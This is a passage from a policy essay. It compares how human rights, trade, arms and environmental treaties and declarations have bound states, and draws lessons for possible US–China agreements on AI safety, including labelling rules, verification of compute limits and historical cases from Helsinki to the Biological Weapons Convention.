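This conflicts with Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory, in which a dictator's signature discourages the opposition. Hollyer and Rosendorff measured how long rulers survived rather than how much people protested, so Conrad and Ritter's evidence is more direct on this point. But Conrad and Ritter compare repression with a forecast, and a government can repress less than forecast and still repress heavily. Their mechanism may also be weaker for AI safety, because far fewer people would risk arrest over a missing model evaluation than over the torture of their relatives.

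### Two treaty records

Anyone who judged the two AI rivals by counting ratifications would think that China was the more committed to human rights.

| Core treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | Ratified 1994 | Joined 1981 |
| Civil and political rights | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1998, not ratified |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | Signed 1977, not ratified | Ratified 2001 |
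| Discrimination against women | Signed 1980, not ratified | Ratified 1980 |
| Torture | Ratified 1994 | Ratified 1988 |
| Children's rights | Signed 1995, not ratified | Ratified 1992 |

China has not ratified the covenant that guarantees free speech, assembly and fair trials. If Chinese leaders thought that nobody could ever use it against them, they would have had little reason to hold back for 28 years. Their caution had some basis, because Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for democracy, pointed out that the government had signed the covenant. A court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo, who co-wrote the manifesto, to eleven years in prison. The signature gave campaigners a standard to quote, as Simmons would expect, but they had no court or legislature that could act on it.

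China ratified the torture convention before the United States did. Vreeland's explanation does not fit this case well, because the Communist Party had no opposition parties to placate. China also refused to let the convention's committee investigate reports of systematic torture.

Simmons treats the United States as the standard false negative, because it protects women and children reasonably well in domestic law but has not ratified the treaties on either. Treaties are hard to get through the Senate, and individual states resist those that reach into their own powers. The United States did ratify the covenant on civil and political rights, but it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they had committed as children. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2005 on constitutional grounds, so American conduct came to match the treaty without the treaty having required it.

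The United States also accepted the torture convention's optional clause that lets other members complain about violations. In Hathaway's first study, countries that accepted this clause had much less torture. Yet the Central Intelligence Agency tortured prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. Judges dismissed several of the victims' lawsuits after the government argued that hearing them would expose state secrets. Even independent courts can be of little use when a government invokes national security.

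### From principle to rule in China

In 2019, China endorsed the G20 principles, whose transparency principle included making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system. Chinese regulators have since turned a version of this into detailed law. In November 2019, three agencies told online audio and video services to label recordings fabricated with AI. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar technology, extended labelling to other kinds of content from January 2023, and rules on generative AI repeated the duty that August. In March 2025, four agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued measures solely on labelling. Since September 2025, AI services have had to put visible labels on generated content that could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label in the file's data, and platforms must check for it. A compulsory national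 standard sets out the format.

Party leaders set a direction for these rules, ministries wrote drafts, companies and scholars commented, and standards bodies worked out the technical details, all without a parliamentary vote. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also serves as the office of a party commission that Xi heads. In June 2025 it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Courts have helped too. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, partly because the service had not labelled its output or warned its users.

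China moved from principle to enforceable rule faster than the American federal government has, but this is weak evidence that the G20 text constrained it. The agencies that wrote the 2025 measures cited the Cybersecurity Law and three earlier Chinese regulations as their basis, not any international document. Chinese leaders would probably have required labels without the G20, since deepfakes help fraudsters and can spread rumours that the party wants to suppress. Labelling rules are also among the easiest AI rules to check, so success with them is little guide to how rules on dangerous capabilities would fare.

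Holding the government itself to a principle is much harder. The political scientist Kevin O'Brien calls it "rightful resistance" when Chinese villagers use Beijing's own laws and policies against local officials who ignore them. Simmons suggests that ratified treaties can serve the same purpose where courts are unreliable. An engineer at a state laboratory might quote Xi's phrase "always under human control" to a reckless manager. But if Xi or a successor dropped the phrase, the engineer would have nobody above the manager to appeal to.

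### From principle to rule in the United States

An American president can drop an AI principle as easily as adopt one. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained the usual clause denying anyone the right to enforce it in court, and Trump revoked it without needing anyone's consent. The order therefore lacked the protection that litigants and veto players can give a treaty.

Statutes last longer because no president can repeal them alone. In December 2024, a month after Biden and Xi's statement in Lima, Congress wrote a similar policy on human control of nuclear weapons into the annual defence law. However, members of Congress had proposed stronger versions in 2023, so the idea predates the Lima statement, and the provision is a statement of policy, which gives nobody grounds to sue. In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report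 serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The federal government, which had endorsed the international principles, was moving away from such requirements.

The Trump administration has preferred agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

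Those deadlines make the Accord easier to check than the Bletchley Declaration, because by February anyone can ask which companies have named an auditor. But the White House can extend a deadline or forget about it without any legislature's agreement. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for deceiving consumers if it advertised an audit that never took place, but no such remedy exists if the government loses interest. The Accord came five days after Xi's visit to Washington, but it binds only American companies and doesn't depend on anything China does, so the timing is poor evidence that the talks produced it.

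On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as alarmism. Campaigners use treaties in a similar way, to hold powerful people to their own words.

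The plaintiffs face serious obstacles, though. A warning is not a promise, and the main California law of this kind lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, which is difficult to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. The United States has endorsed several declarations on AI safety, but plaintiffs cannot enforce any of them, so the non-profits used a business statute to sue the companies instead of the government.

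### Can regulators replace courts?

A China specialist might object that this focus on courts and campaigners reflects a Western view of how rules work. Chinese regulators can inspect a company and take its product offline within days, without waiting for a victim to sue. They can also demand internal documents, which eases the problem of proof that Lupu identified. American agencies have similar powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, can keep an unsafe reactor shut without a lawsuit. Most AI safety measures concern what companies do, so a strong regulator may well achieve more than a strong court.

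The objection is right about companies, and even about lower officials when the top leadership cares enough. Since 2016, Beijing has sent inspection teams to the provinces to enforce environmental rules, and these teams have had thousands of local officials disciplined. If Chinese leaders decided that dangerous models needed testing before release, they could probably enforce that nationwide within a year or so.

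But a regulator that answers to the leadership cannot make the leadership keep its promises. The Cyberspace Administration will enforce labelling rules for as long as Xi wants them, so its work is good evidence of what he wants now but gives a rival no protection if he changes his mind. American regulators have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Presidents appoint their heads, but companies and citizens can challenge an agency in court, and Congress can question its officials in public.

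The American advantage shrinks for promises about the military, such as the Shenzhen pledge that Bessent described. American judges usually decline to review military decisions, and the torture cases show how far secrecy can limit their review. Congress could still hold hearings or withhold money if its members learned that the armed forces had broken the pledge. In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, would have to notice the breach and object.

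## Enforcement and reciprocity: evidence from other kinds of treaty

No global police force enforces human rights treaties, as Hafner-Burton notes in *International Regimes for Human Rights* (2012), although regional courts in Europe, Africa and the Americas provide some enforcement. But a government that breaks a trade treaty can expect retaliation. If treaties with stronger penalties work better, the human rights record may be too pessimistic a guide to AI.

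### Fifty-three treaties compared

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, and his colleagues published the first review of statistical research on treaties of every kind. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies. His co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail to combine. The combined analysis covered 53 treaties.

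Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but they found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and sharing information did not help. This fits Hathaway's finding that states which let others file complaints about torture already tortured less and did not improve further.

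The team converted each result into a Z-statistic so that it could combine studies of different subjects, such as tariffs and torture. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate. If a treaty raised trade by an estimated 10%, with a standard error of 4 points, the Z is 2.5. If a treaty improved a torture score by an estimated 0.2, with a standard error of 0.2, the Z is 1. The researchers can then average the two results despite their different units.

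But a Z-statistic measures how confident we can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. If the trade study had four times as many observations, its standard error would roughly halve and its Z would rise to 5, but the estimated increase in trade would still be only 10%. Economists have figures for thousands of pairs of trading countries over decades, while a security treaty may have a dozen members and one crisis to study. Some of the gap between trade and other fields may therefore come from better data on trade.

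Pooling also doesn't remove a bias that the original studies share. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) tested whether membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), was associated with outcomes that have little or no theoretical connection to it. They found a statistically significant association with 34% of these outcomes, when chance alone should produce about 5%. Members evidently differ from other countries in ways that the usual controls miss. Such differences could produce results like the lower child labour and easier migration that Poirier and Hoffman list among the GATT's largest benefits.

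The finding on enforcement rests on even less evidence. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, along with two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. All the evidence that enforcement helps outside trade and finance therefore comes from two environmental treaties. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

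Security is the field closest to AI rivalry, but the review's evidence is thinnest there. Security treaties share those 28 places with three other fields, and the team excluded treaties between only two countries, including the American–Soviet arms agreements. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade may be "insufficiently studied" rather than useless. The review gives no good reason to think that an AI agreement between two rivals would fail, and only a weak reason to think that enforcement would make it work.

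Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also did better. Poirier suggests that a few countries may be more like-minded or feel more accountable, and that large conferences may weaken a text until everyone can accept it. The United States and China would be the smallest possible forum, but they are not like-minded, so they could expect only part of that advantage.

Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies measuring a treaty's effect from its signing found the largest benefits, while those measuring from ratification found much smaller ones and those measuring from entry into force found none. He takes this to mean that treaties work by changing what officials consider normal rather than through the law. If he is right, AI declarations could work even though governments don't ratify them. But the same pattern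 would appear if governments signed treaties when they were already behaving well.

### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

Researchers' long argument about one clause of a finance treaty shows how they try to tell these explanations apart. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. For example, a government would break this promise by stopping an importer from buying dollars to pay for a shipment of medicine. A member cannot withdraw its acceptance, but the IMF neither directly rewards members for accepting nor punishes them for staying out.

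Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted the clause restricted payments in 26% of the years on record, compared with 76% for other members. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons found in 2000 that acceptance still made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She argued that governments accepted the clause to win investors' trust and would lose that trust if they broke their word.

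Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined the same countries before they signed and found that the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years beforehand. During those four years, they behaved much like countries that had already signed. This was partly because IMF staff usually persuaded a government to lift its restrictions before urging it to accept the clause. Governments behaved best in the year they signed and slipped somewhat afterwards.

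To separate the clause's effect from that of the kind of government that accepted it, von Stein estimated three equations together: one for whether a state signs, one for whether a signatory restricts payments and one for whether a non-signatory does. Each equation leaves out factors that are hard to observe, such as a finance minister's private enthusiasm for open markets. If the unexplained part of signing is correlated with the unexplained part of good behaviour, the model attributes the shared part to the type of government rather than to the treaty. For signatories, the correlation between the unexplained parts of signing and restricting was −0.53, which suggests strong screening. After she allowed for this, the clause reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing later.

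Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that signs in good faith may still be tempted to impose restrictions in the next currency crisis, and its promise then gives it a reason not to. They added that the treaty may cause some of the improvement seen before signing, just as an upcoming exam causes students to revise.

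They also disputed the statistics. When they reran von Stein's model without its correction for screening, the first-year estimate rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points, still far below Simmons's 27. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions. Von Stein's model also included a variable that identified almost perfectly which countries had signed, and the method has no valid solution under that condition.

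Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, in which researchers pair each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. For each of 66 signatories, they took the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after, then searched 1,634 six-year records of other countries for a partner. The partner had to have restricted payments equally often in the first four years and to resemble the signatory in growth, reserves and dealings with the IMF. They also compared openness to foreign capital, GATT membership and democracy, as indicators of a government's will to open its economy. They found partners for 42 to 47 countries, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

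Matching is easier to check than von Stein's model because anyone can read the list of pairs and look for differences the researchers missed. But matching doesn't correct for those differences. For example, a minister might sign because they had already decided to keep payments free, while the minister in the paired country had made no such decision. The interval is also very wide, and the result covers only one year after signing. Screening therefore seems well established in this case, and constraint is likely, though its size and duration are uncertain.

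Article VIII had two advantages that AI declarations lack. First, the IMF expected good conduct before it encouraged a member to accept the article's obligations, whereas nobody had to test a model before endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. An AI agreement could screen members in the same way by requiring them to publish, say, a year of safety test results before joining. Second, investors could see new payment restrictions and move their money elsewhere. No comparable group watches how governments handle dangerous AI models.

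### When market access depends on conduct

Some trade agreements make trade benefits conditional on respect for particular human rights, while others only state the principle. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton calls these terms "hard" and "soft" respectively. The European Union's association agreements with Mediterranean countries have hard terms, while the treaty of the West African Economic and Monetary Union has soft ones. Using data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002, she found that agreements with hard terms often reduced repression. Agreements with soft terms did not do so systematically, and neither did human rights treaties.

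Her explanation is that persuading a ruler who stays in power through torture means changing what that ruler believes and wants, which is slow if it works at all. Coercion requires only that the ruler value access to a market more than a particular act of repression. The threat is often enough, because both sides save money if the ruler gives in before sanctions begin.

Mauritania's case shows how hard it can be to tell why a country received trade benefits. Its government set up an office whose duties included addressing slavery, and in 1999 Bill Clinton announced that the country would receive American trade benefits. But as ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* notes, Mauritania had also recognised Israel and cut diplomatic ties with Iraq, steps that Washington wanted at least as much as action on slavery.

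The general finding is open to the same doubt. Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, objected that governments consider hard terms before they join. They matched similar countries, using data up to 2009, and found that the agreements were unlikely to improve conduct. If they are right, hard terms mostly keep out governments that expect to break them. Hafner-Burton's later review similarly found that repressive states tended to avoid human rights treaties that added new monitoring.

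For AI, either result would make an enforceable promise better evidence of cooperation than a declaration. The disagreement matters more to negotiators, who want to know whether adding a penalty would improve a rival's conduct or only drive it away.

### Where the human rights comparison fails

If one AI rival breaks a limit, the other can respond by breaking it too, a response that makes no sense when the violation is torture. The rivals will also face each other again next year. Retaliation and repeated meetings can change the outcome of the invented game from earlier. In that game, each state gets 3 if both hold back from deploying a risky military system, 1 if both deploy, and 4 if it alone deploys, so both deploy if they meet only once.

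Suppose instead that they choose every year, and that each holds back until it discovers that the other has deployed, after which it deploys for good. Let *T* be the yearly value of deploying alone, *k* the number of years before the rival notices, and *d* the weight a government gives next year relative to this one, from 0 to 1. A government that cheats gets *T* for *k* years and then 1 a year for ever. It does at least as well by holding back, and getting 3 every year, if

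*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 1).

The table gives the smallest *d* for which restraint lasts.

| Value of deploying alone (*T*) | Rival notices after 1 year | Rival notices after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the system endangers its owner) | Any | Any |
| 4 (the original game) | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 7 (a lead is very valuable) | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The possibility of retaliation should make us more optimistic about AI than about human rights. In the original game, with quick detection, even a government that values next year's payoff at only a third of this year's will hold back. A shared interest in avoiding accidents also helps. If the payoff from deploying alone is only 2, even impatient governments can keep the bargain, provided they trust each other.

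Fear of falling behind has the opposite effect, because it raises the value of deploying alone. A government that delays a powerful AI system might lose ground to a foreign rival, unlike one that stops torturing prisoners. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lawmakers in Washington and Beijing seem to have retreated from stricter AI rules for this reason. The model may understate the problem, because it assumes that the rival can still retaliate after discovering the breach. The threat of later retaliation will not deter leaders who believe that a few months' lead could bring lasting dominance.

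Secrecy also makes cooperation less likely. A skipped safety test may leave nothing an outsider can see, unlike torture, which leaves victims, relatives and sometimes bodies. In the original game, the weight that governments must give the future for cooperation to hold roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.69, when violations take three years to discover instead of one.

Retaliation in kind also enforces some promises better than others. If China stopped testing whether its models could help terrorists make a bioweapon, the United States would only endanger its own citizens by cancelling its tests in reply. But it could stop sharing its test results with China. Reciprocity can protect matching limits and exchanges of information, but it does little for precautions each side needs anyway.

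Rival states would therefore probably cooperate more than the human rights record suggests on incident warnings and on keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, where both sides fear accidents and have little to gain by cheating. They may cooperate less than it suggests on limits on the most capable models, where a breach could be valuable and hard to see.

Trade is a better comparison for reciprocity, but breaches are harder to hide in trade than they would be in AI. Exporters notice a new tariff at the border and complain to their government, which can respond within months. That may be why trade treaties worked even without formal enforcement, although some may also have required little that members did not already want to do. An AI agreement would be more like a trade treaty if each side could see what the other was doing.

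### Penalties that rivals could use

The United States could punish a breach by withholding advanced chips, and either country could close part of its market to the other's AI products. China could also withhold refined rare earths, which many electronics and weapons makers need. But a penalty enforces a commitment only if it depends on whether the other side complies. American chip controls have not worked this way. The Commerce Department moved to tighten them the same week as the Shenzhen summit. If Chinese leaders expect new restrictions whatever they do, they have no reason to accept safety limits for the sake of chips.

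Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips, which might replace some country-wide bans. Sales could then depend on the buyer's conduct, as trade benefits do in Hafner-Burton's hard agreements. Washington would have to be willing to sell, though, and officials who want to preserve an American lead would object. The threat of withholding chips would also become less effective as Chinese companies learned to make comparable ones.

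Reciprocal suspension is easier to carry out and needs no court. If one government stopped reporting incidents, the other could stop too, and either could offer to resume. This works only if both governments value the warnings they receive, because otherwise neither has anything useful to withhold. A government could also mistake a late report for a deliberate breach and end a useful exchange, so a short, announced pause would be safer than the permanent retaliation in the model above.

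### What inspectors could check

Both kinds of penalty depend on someone detecting the breach. Baker and colleagues examined how states could check rules on the largest AI projects, those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would need to confirm that a state had described its declared computing accurately and was not hiding other large projects.

Suppose a developer declares that it spent March training a model within an agreed limit. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training on a small group of computers that both governments trust, to see whether they got the same results. Power meters at the data centre would help show whether its chips had done more work than the developer declared. Neither check would reveal a second, secret data centre, so states would also need intelligence work, perhaps using satellite images.

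The researchers describe six layers of verification that could each provide separate evidence.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they compute for confidential analysis | Simple versions are common, but a determined state could probably evade them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Needs new hardware and methods of analysis |
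| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare a data centre's physical activity with its declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other's projects | In use for other agreements, but hard for third parties to check |

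The methods that states could use soonest all rely on people, and they would not work equally well in the United States and China. An American engineer who saw a violation could go to Congress or a newspaper, but a Chinese engineer would risk prison for doing the same and might doubt that any official programme could offer protection. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but they often cannot reveal how they know something, which makes an accusation easy to deny.

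The technical methods could reduce this imbalance, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. Inspectors who can enter a known site can count its chips relatively easily, but proving what those chips computed is much harder, especially without exposing the model to theft. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts to attack the proposed systems before any government relies on them.

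Even perfect inspection would show only that a state had followed a technical rule. A model might pass an agreed test for dangerous knowledge because the test was poor, and a small system built for hacking might fall below the size that inspectors monitor. The promise in the Shenzhen pledge is even harder to check, because an inspector who had counted every chip in a military data centre would not know whether an officer had thought about an AI system's advice before approving it.

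## Historical cases: declarations that later bound states and declarations that did not

States have sometimes kept to a declaration for decades, or turned it into law, with hardly any inspection. Seven famous cases since 1948 show how declarations succeeded or failed in this way. Six began as non-binding texts. The seventh, the ban on biological weapons, was a treaty from the start, so it helps test whether the declarations that failed did so because they lacked legal force.

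### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1948

On 10 December 1948, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose thirty articles cover rights including education and freedom from torture. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui note that until then, states had mostly limited themselves to declarations of intent and a few treaties. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the commission that drafted the declaration, told the Assembly that it was not a treaty and created no legal obligation.

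The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was easy to accept because it was not legally binding. American delegates could vote for equality before the law while southern states enforced racial segregation. The declaration passed in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions from the Soviet Union and its allies, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Cold War rivals agreed less on human rights then than the United States and China have on AI.

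The commission had always meant to follow the declaration with a binding covenant, but the work was slow. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration announced that the United States would not join one. Western and Soviet governments also disagreed about which rights mattered most, and the Assembly divided the project into one covenant on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights. It adopted both in 1966, and they came into force in 1976, 28 years after the declaration, once 35 states had ratified each.

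Neither superpower did much to turn the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into binding covenants. The United Nations grew from 58 members in 1948 to 122 by the end of 1966, and many of the new members were former colonies that wanted international law against racial discrimination. The UN Commission on Human Rights also kept working on the drafts while the great powers lost interest. The declaration clearly led to binding law, but it is much less clear whether it improved conduct, because ratification of the covenants is a poor guide to how governments treat people.

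### The Helsinki Final Act, 1975

The leaders of 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe, signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. They chose not to make it a treaty. Its ten principles included respect for existing borders, non-intervention in other states' internal affairs and respect for human rights.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted Western governments to accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. The National Post's *How the Helsinki Accords helped end communism* (2025) describes the signing of the accords as a diplomatic triumph he had long desired. Western governments wanted the language on human rights, which seemed a small concession for Brezhnev to make. LeBlanc (2002), in a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, recalls that most people at the time expected non-intervention to take precedence over human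 rights if the two principles ever conflicted.

Soviet newspapers printed the whole text of the Final Act, and some readers took its commitments seriously. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few others formed a group in Moscow to report violations, and similar groups appeared elsewhere in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Czechoslovak dissidents who published Charter 77 the following January cited both the Final Act and the two UN covenants, which their government had ratified and which had just come into force. The police responded with arrests. Orlov was soon in a labour camp, and in September 1982 the few members of the Moscow group who were still free disbanded it.

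Abroad, the text had more lasting support. The signatories had agreed to hold follow-up conferences, and at Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna Western delegates confronted Soviet ones with the names of prisoners. American embassies in the region began assigning diplomats to keep in touch with independent thinkers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*. The Soviet government stayed in the process because it wanted the military security talks that came with it. At Vienna, in January 1989, it accepted far more detailed human rights commitments.

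*The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001) argues that these norms contributed directly to the fall of communism by changing the East-West agenda and giving opposition groups a common platform. One objection is that other causes were more powerful. The Soviet economy was stagnating, the war in Afghanistan was going badly, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, chose not to use force to save allied governments. The text did not protect Orlov under Brezhnev, and it became much more useful under Gorbachev.

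That objection limits Thomas's argument but does not refute it. By the time repression eased, the Final Act had helped produce dissidents with a shared vocabulary and contacts abroad. It is impossible to measure how much this added to the pressures on the Soviet system, because there is no comparable bloc that did not sign the Act.

The military part of the Final Act is easier to judge. In 1975 the signatories agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. In eleven years a loose promise had become verified cooperation between rivals, although Gorbachev's arrival made a great difference here too.

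### Nuclear weapons in space, 1963

The UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament*, adopted on 17 October 1963, called on all states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. It welcomed earlier statements by the United States and the Soviet Union that they did not intend to do so. A second resolution that December set out general legal principles for the use of space.

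Neither side was giving up much. A bomb in orbit would have been expensive to maintain, harder to aim than a missile in a silo, and over its target only at certain times. But each government had reason to fear that the other might deploy such bombs anyway and force it to follow. The two had come close to nuclear war over Cuba a year earlier and had just signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, so both were looking for further agreements.

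The 1967 Outer Space Treaty repeated the ban in nearly the same words and, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, built on the principles adopted in December 1963. It came into force on 10 October 1967, almost four years after the first resolution. The ban became binding mainly because both governments already wanted it and each knew that the other could answer a breach in kind. This is a pure case of screening, since the resolution recorded intentions the rivals had already announced.

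The Soviet government soon read the ban narrowly to allow a weapon it wanted. It developed a missile that would carry a warhead part of the way round the Earth and drop it on the United States before completing an orbit. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in November 1967 that this did not violate the treaty, and the Soviet military kept the system in service until 1983.

The Outer Space Treaty may soon face a harder test. In February 2024, American intelligence reported a new Russian space capability, which officials later described as a nuclear weapon for destroying satellites. That December, the General Assembly reaffirmed the treaty by 167 votes to 4, over Russian objections (Kuramitsu, 2024, *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*). The treaty gives no one the right to inspect a satellite before launch.

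### Driftnets on the high seas, 1991

In the 1980s, fishing fleets in the Pacific used drift nets thirty to forty miles long that hung near the surface and killed dolphins, turtles and seabirds along with the squid and tuna they were meant for. The UN General Assembly first recommended a moratorium in December 1989, with an exception for fisheries that could show they were well managed. Its resolution *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources* (1991) dropped that exception and called on states to halve drift-net fishing by 30 June 1992 and end it on the high seas by the end of that year.

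The Bangor Daily News reported that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all agreed to comply, although they had opposed a ban and the resolution contained no means of enforcement. They had two good reasons to comply. Scientists who met that year to review data from the North Pacific could not conclude that the nets were harmless, and this doubt counted against the fleets because the 1989 resolution had put the burden of proof on them. The United States, a major buyer of fish, was also threatening to restrict imports.

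Congress then made the threat routine through the *High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act*, which became law in November 1992. Officials had to list countries whose vessels still used the nets, deny those vessels access to American ports and, if the fishing continued, move towards trade sanctions. In findings recorded in the U.S. Code, Congress cited the UN deadline as a reason for the law. Very long driftnets almost disappeared from the North Pacific, according to EBSCO.

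Campaigners also used the law. The Humane Society, an American animal welfare group, sued the US government for failing to list Italy, whose boats were still using driftnets in the Mediterranean, and won in 1996. The resolution had never become binding, but an American court was enforcing a law that followed from it.

Sanctions probably mattered more than the text. When the 1991 resolution was adopted, fleets were reportedly expanding into new waters despite the 1989 one, though the deadline for most oceans had not yet passed. Still, without the resolution Washington would have had more trouble presenting its threat as support for a common rule rather than protection for American fishermen. The case also involved one modest industry, in places that depended more on the American market and American protection than China does.

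### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only one of the seven texts that was binding from the start. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and other states signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it, so the United States gave up almost nothing by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had proposed a treaty with on-site inspections and a ban on research. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated a final text with Washington that omitted both provisions. American officials did not believe that the Soviet Union would accept inspectors,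 and their negotiator, James Leonard, called the result a "gentleman's agreement", as Cross (2021) recounts.

Around the same time, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and concludes that the country was already violating the convention's main provisions when it signed. One of the chief advocates was the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted money for genetics. Colleagues recalled him saying that the party would never pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal.

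Mistrust helped the advocates of the Soviet biological weapons programme. When four Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, their leader complained that the tour was superficial. Scientists in the Soviet programme later recalled that the secret police had told them in briefings that the Americans were still making such weapons. The American government had made this claim more believable by running a deception campaign in the late 1960s to suggest that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in the history summarised by the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviet Union might have matched American restraint but had no reliable way to see it, though it is far from certain that any evidence would have satisfied Soviet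 generals.

The convention did make the Soviet Union more secretive about its biological programme. Zilinskas writes that the programme was classified more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

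Fourteen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. In the original version of the invented game described earlier, if a breach stays hidden for that long, restraint lasts only if governments value next year at more than 92% of this year. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, so nothing forced Moscow to comply. The United States was keeping a commitment it had made on its own three years before the convention was signed.

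### The Obama–Xi understanding, 2015

After meeting in Washington in September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its companies compete. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, and they did not explain how to distinguish the two. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) notes that no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American view that the two were distinct.

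Xi had reasons to agree. American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for hacking companies, and in the weeks before the summit Obama's officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions. Xi was also cracking down on corruption and trying to bring the army's hackers under central control, so a promise to stop freelance theft suited those plans.

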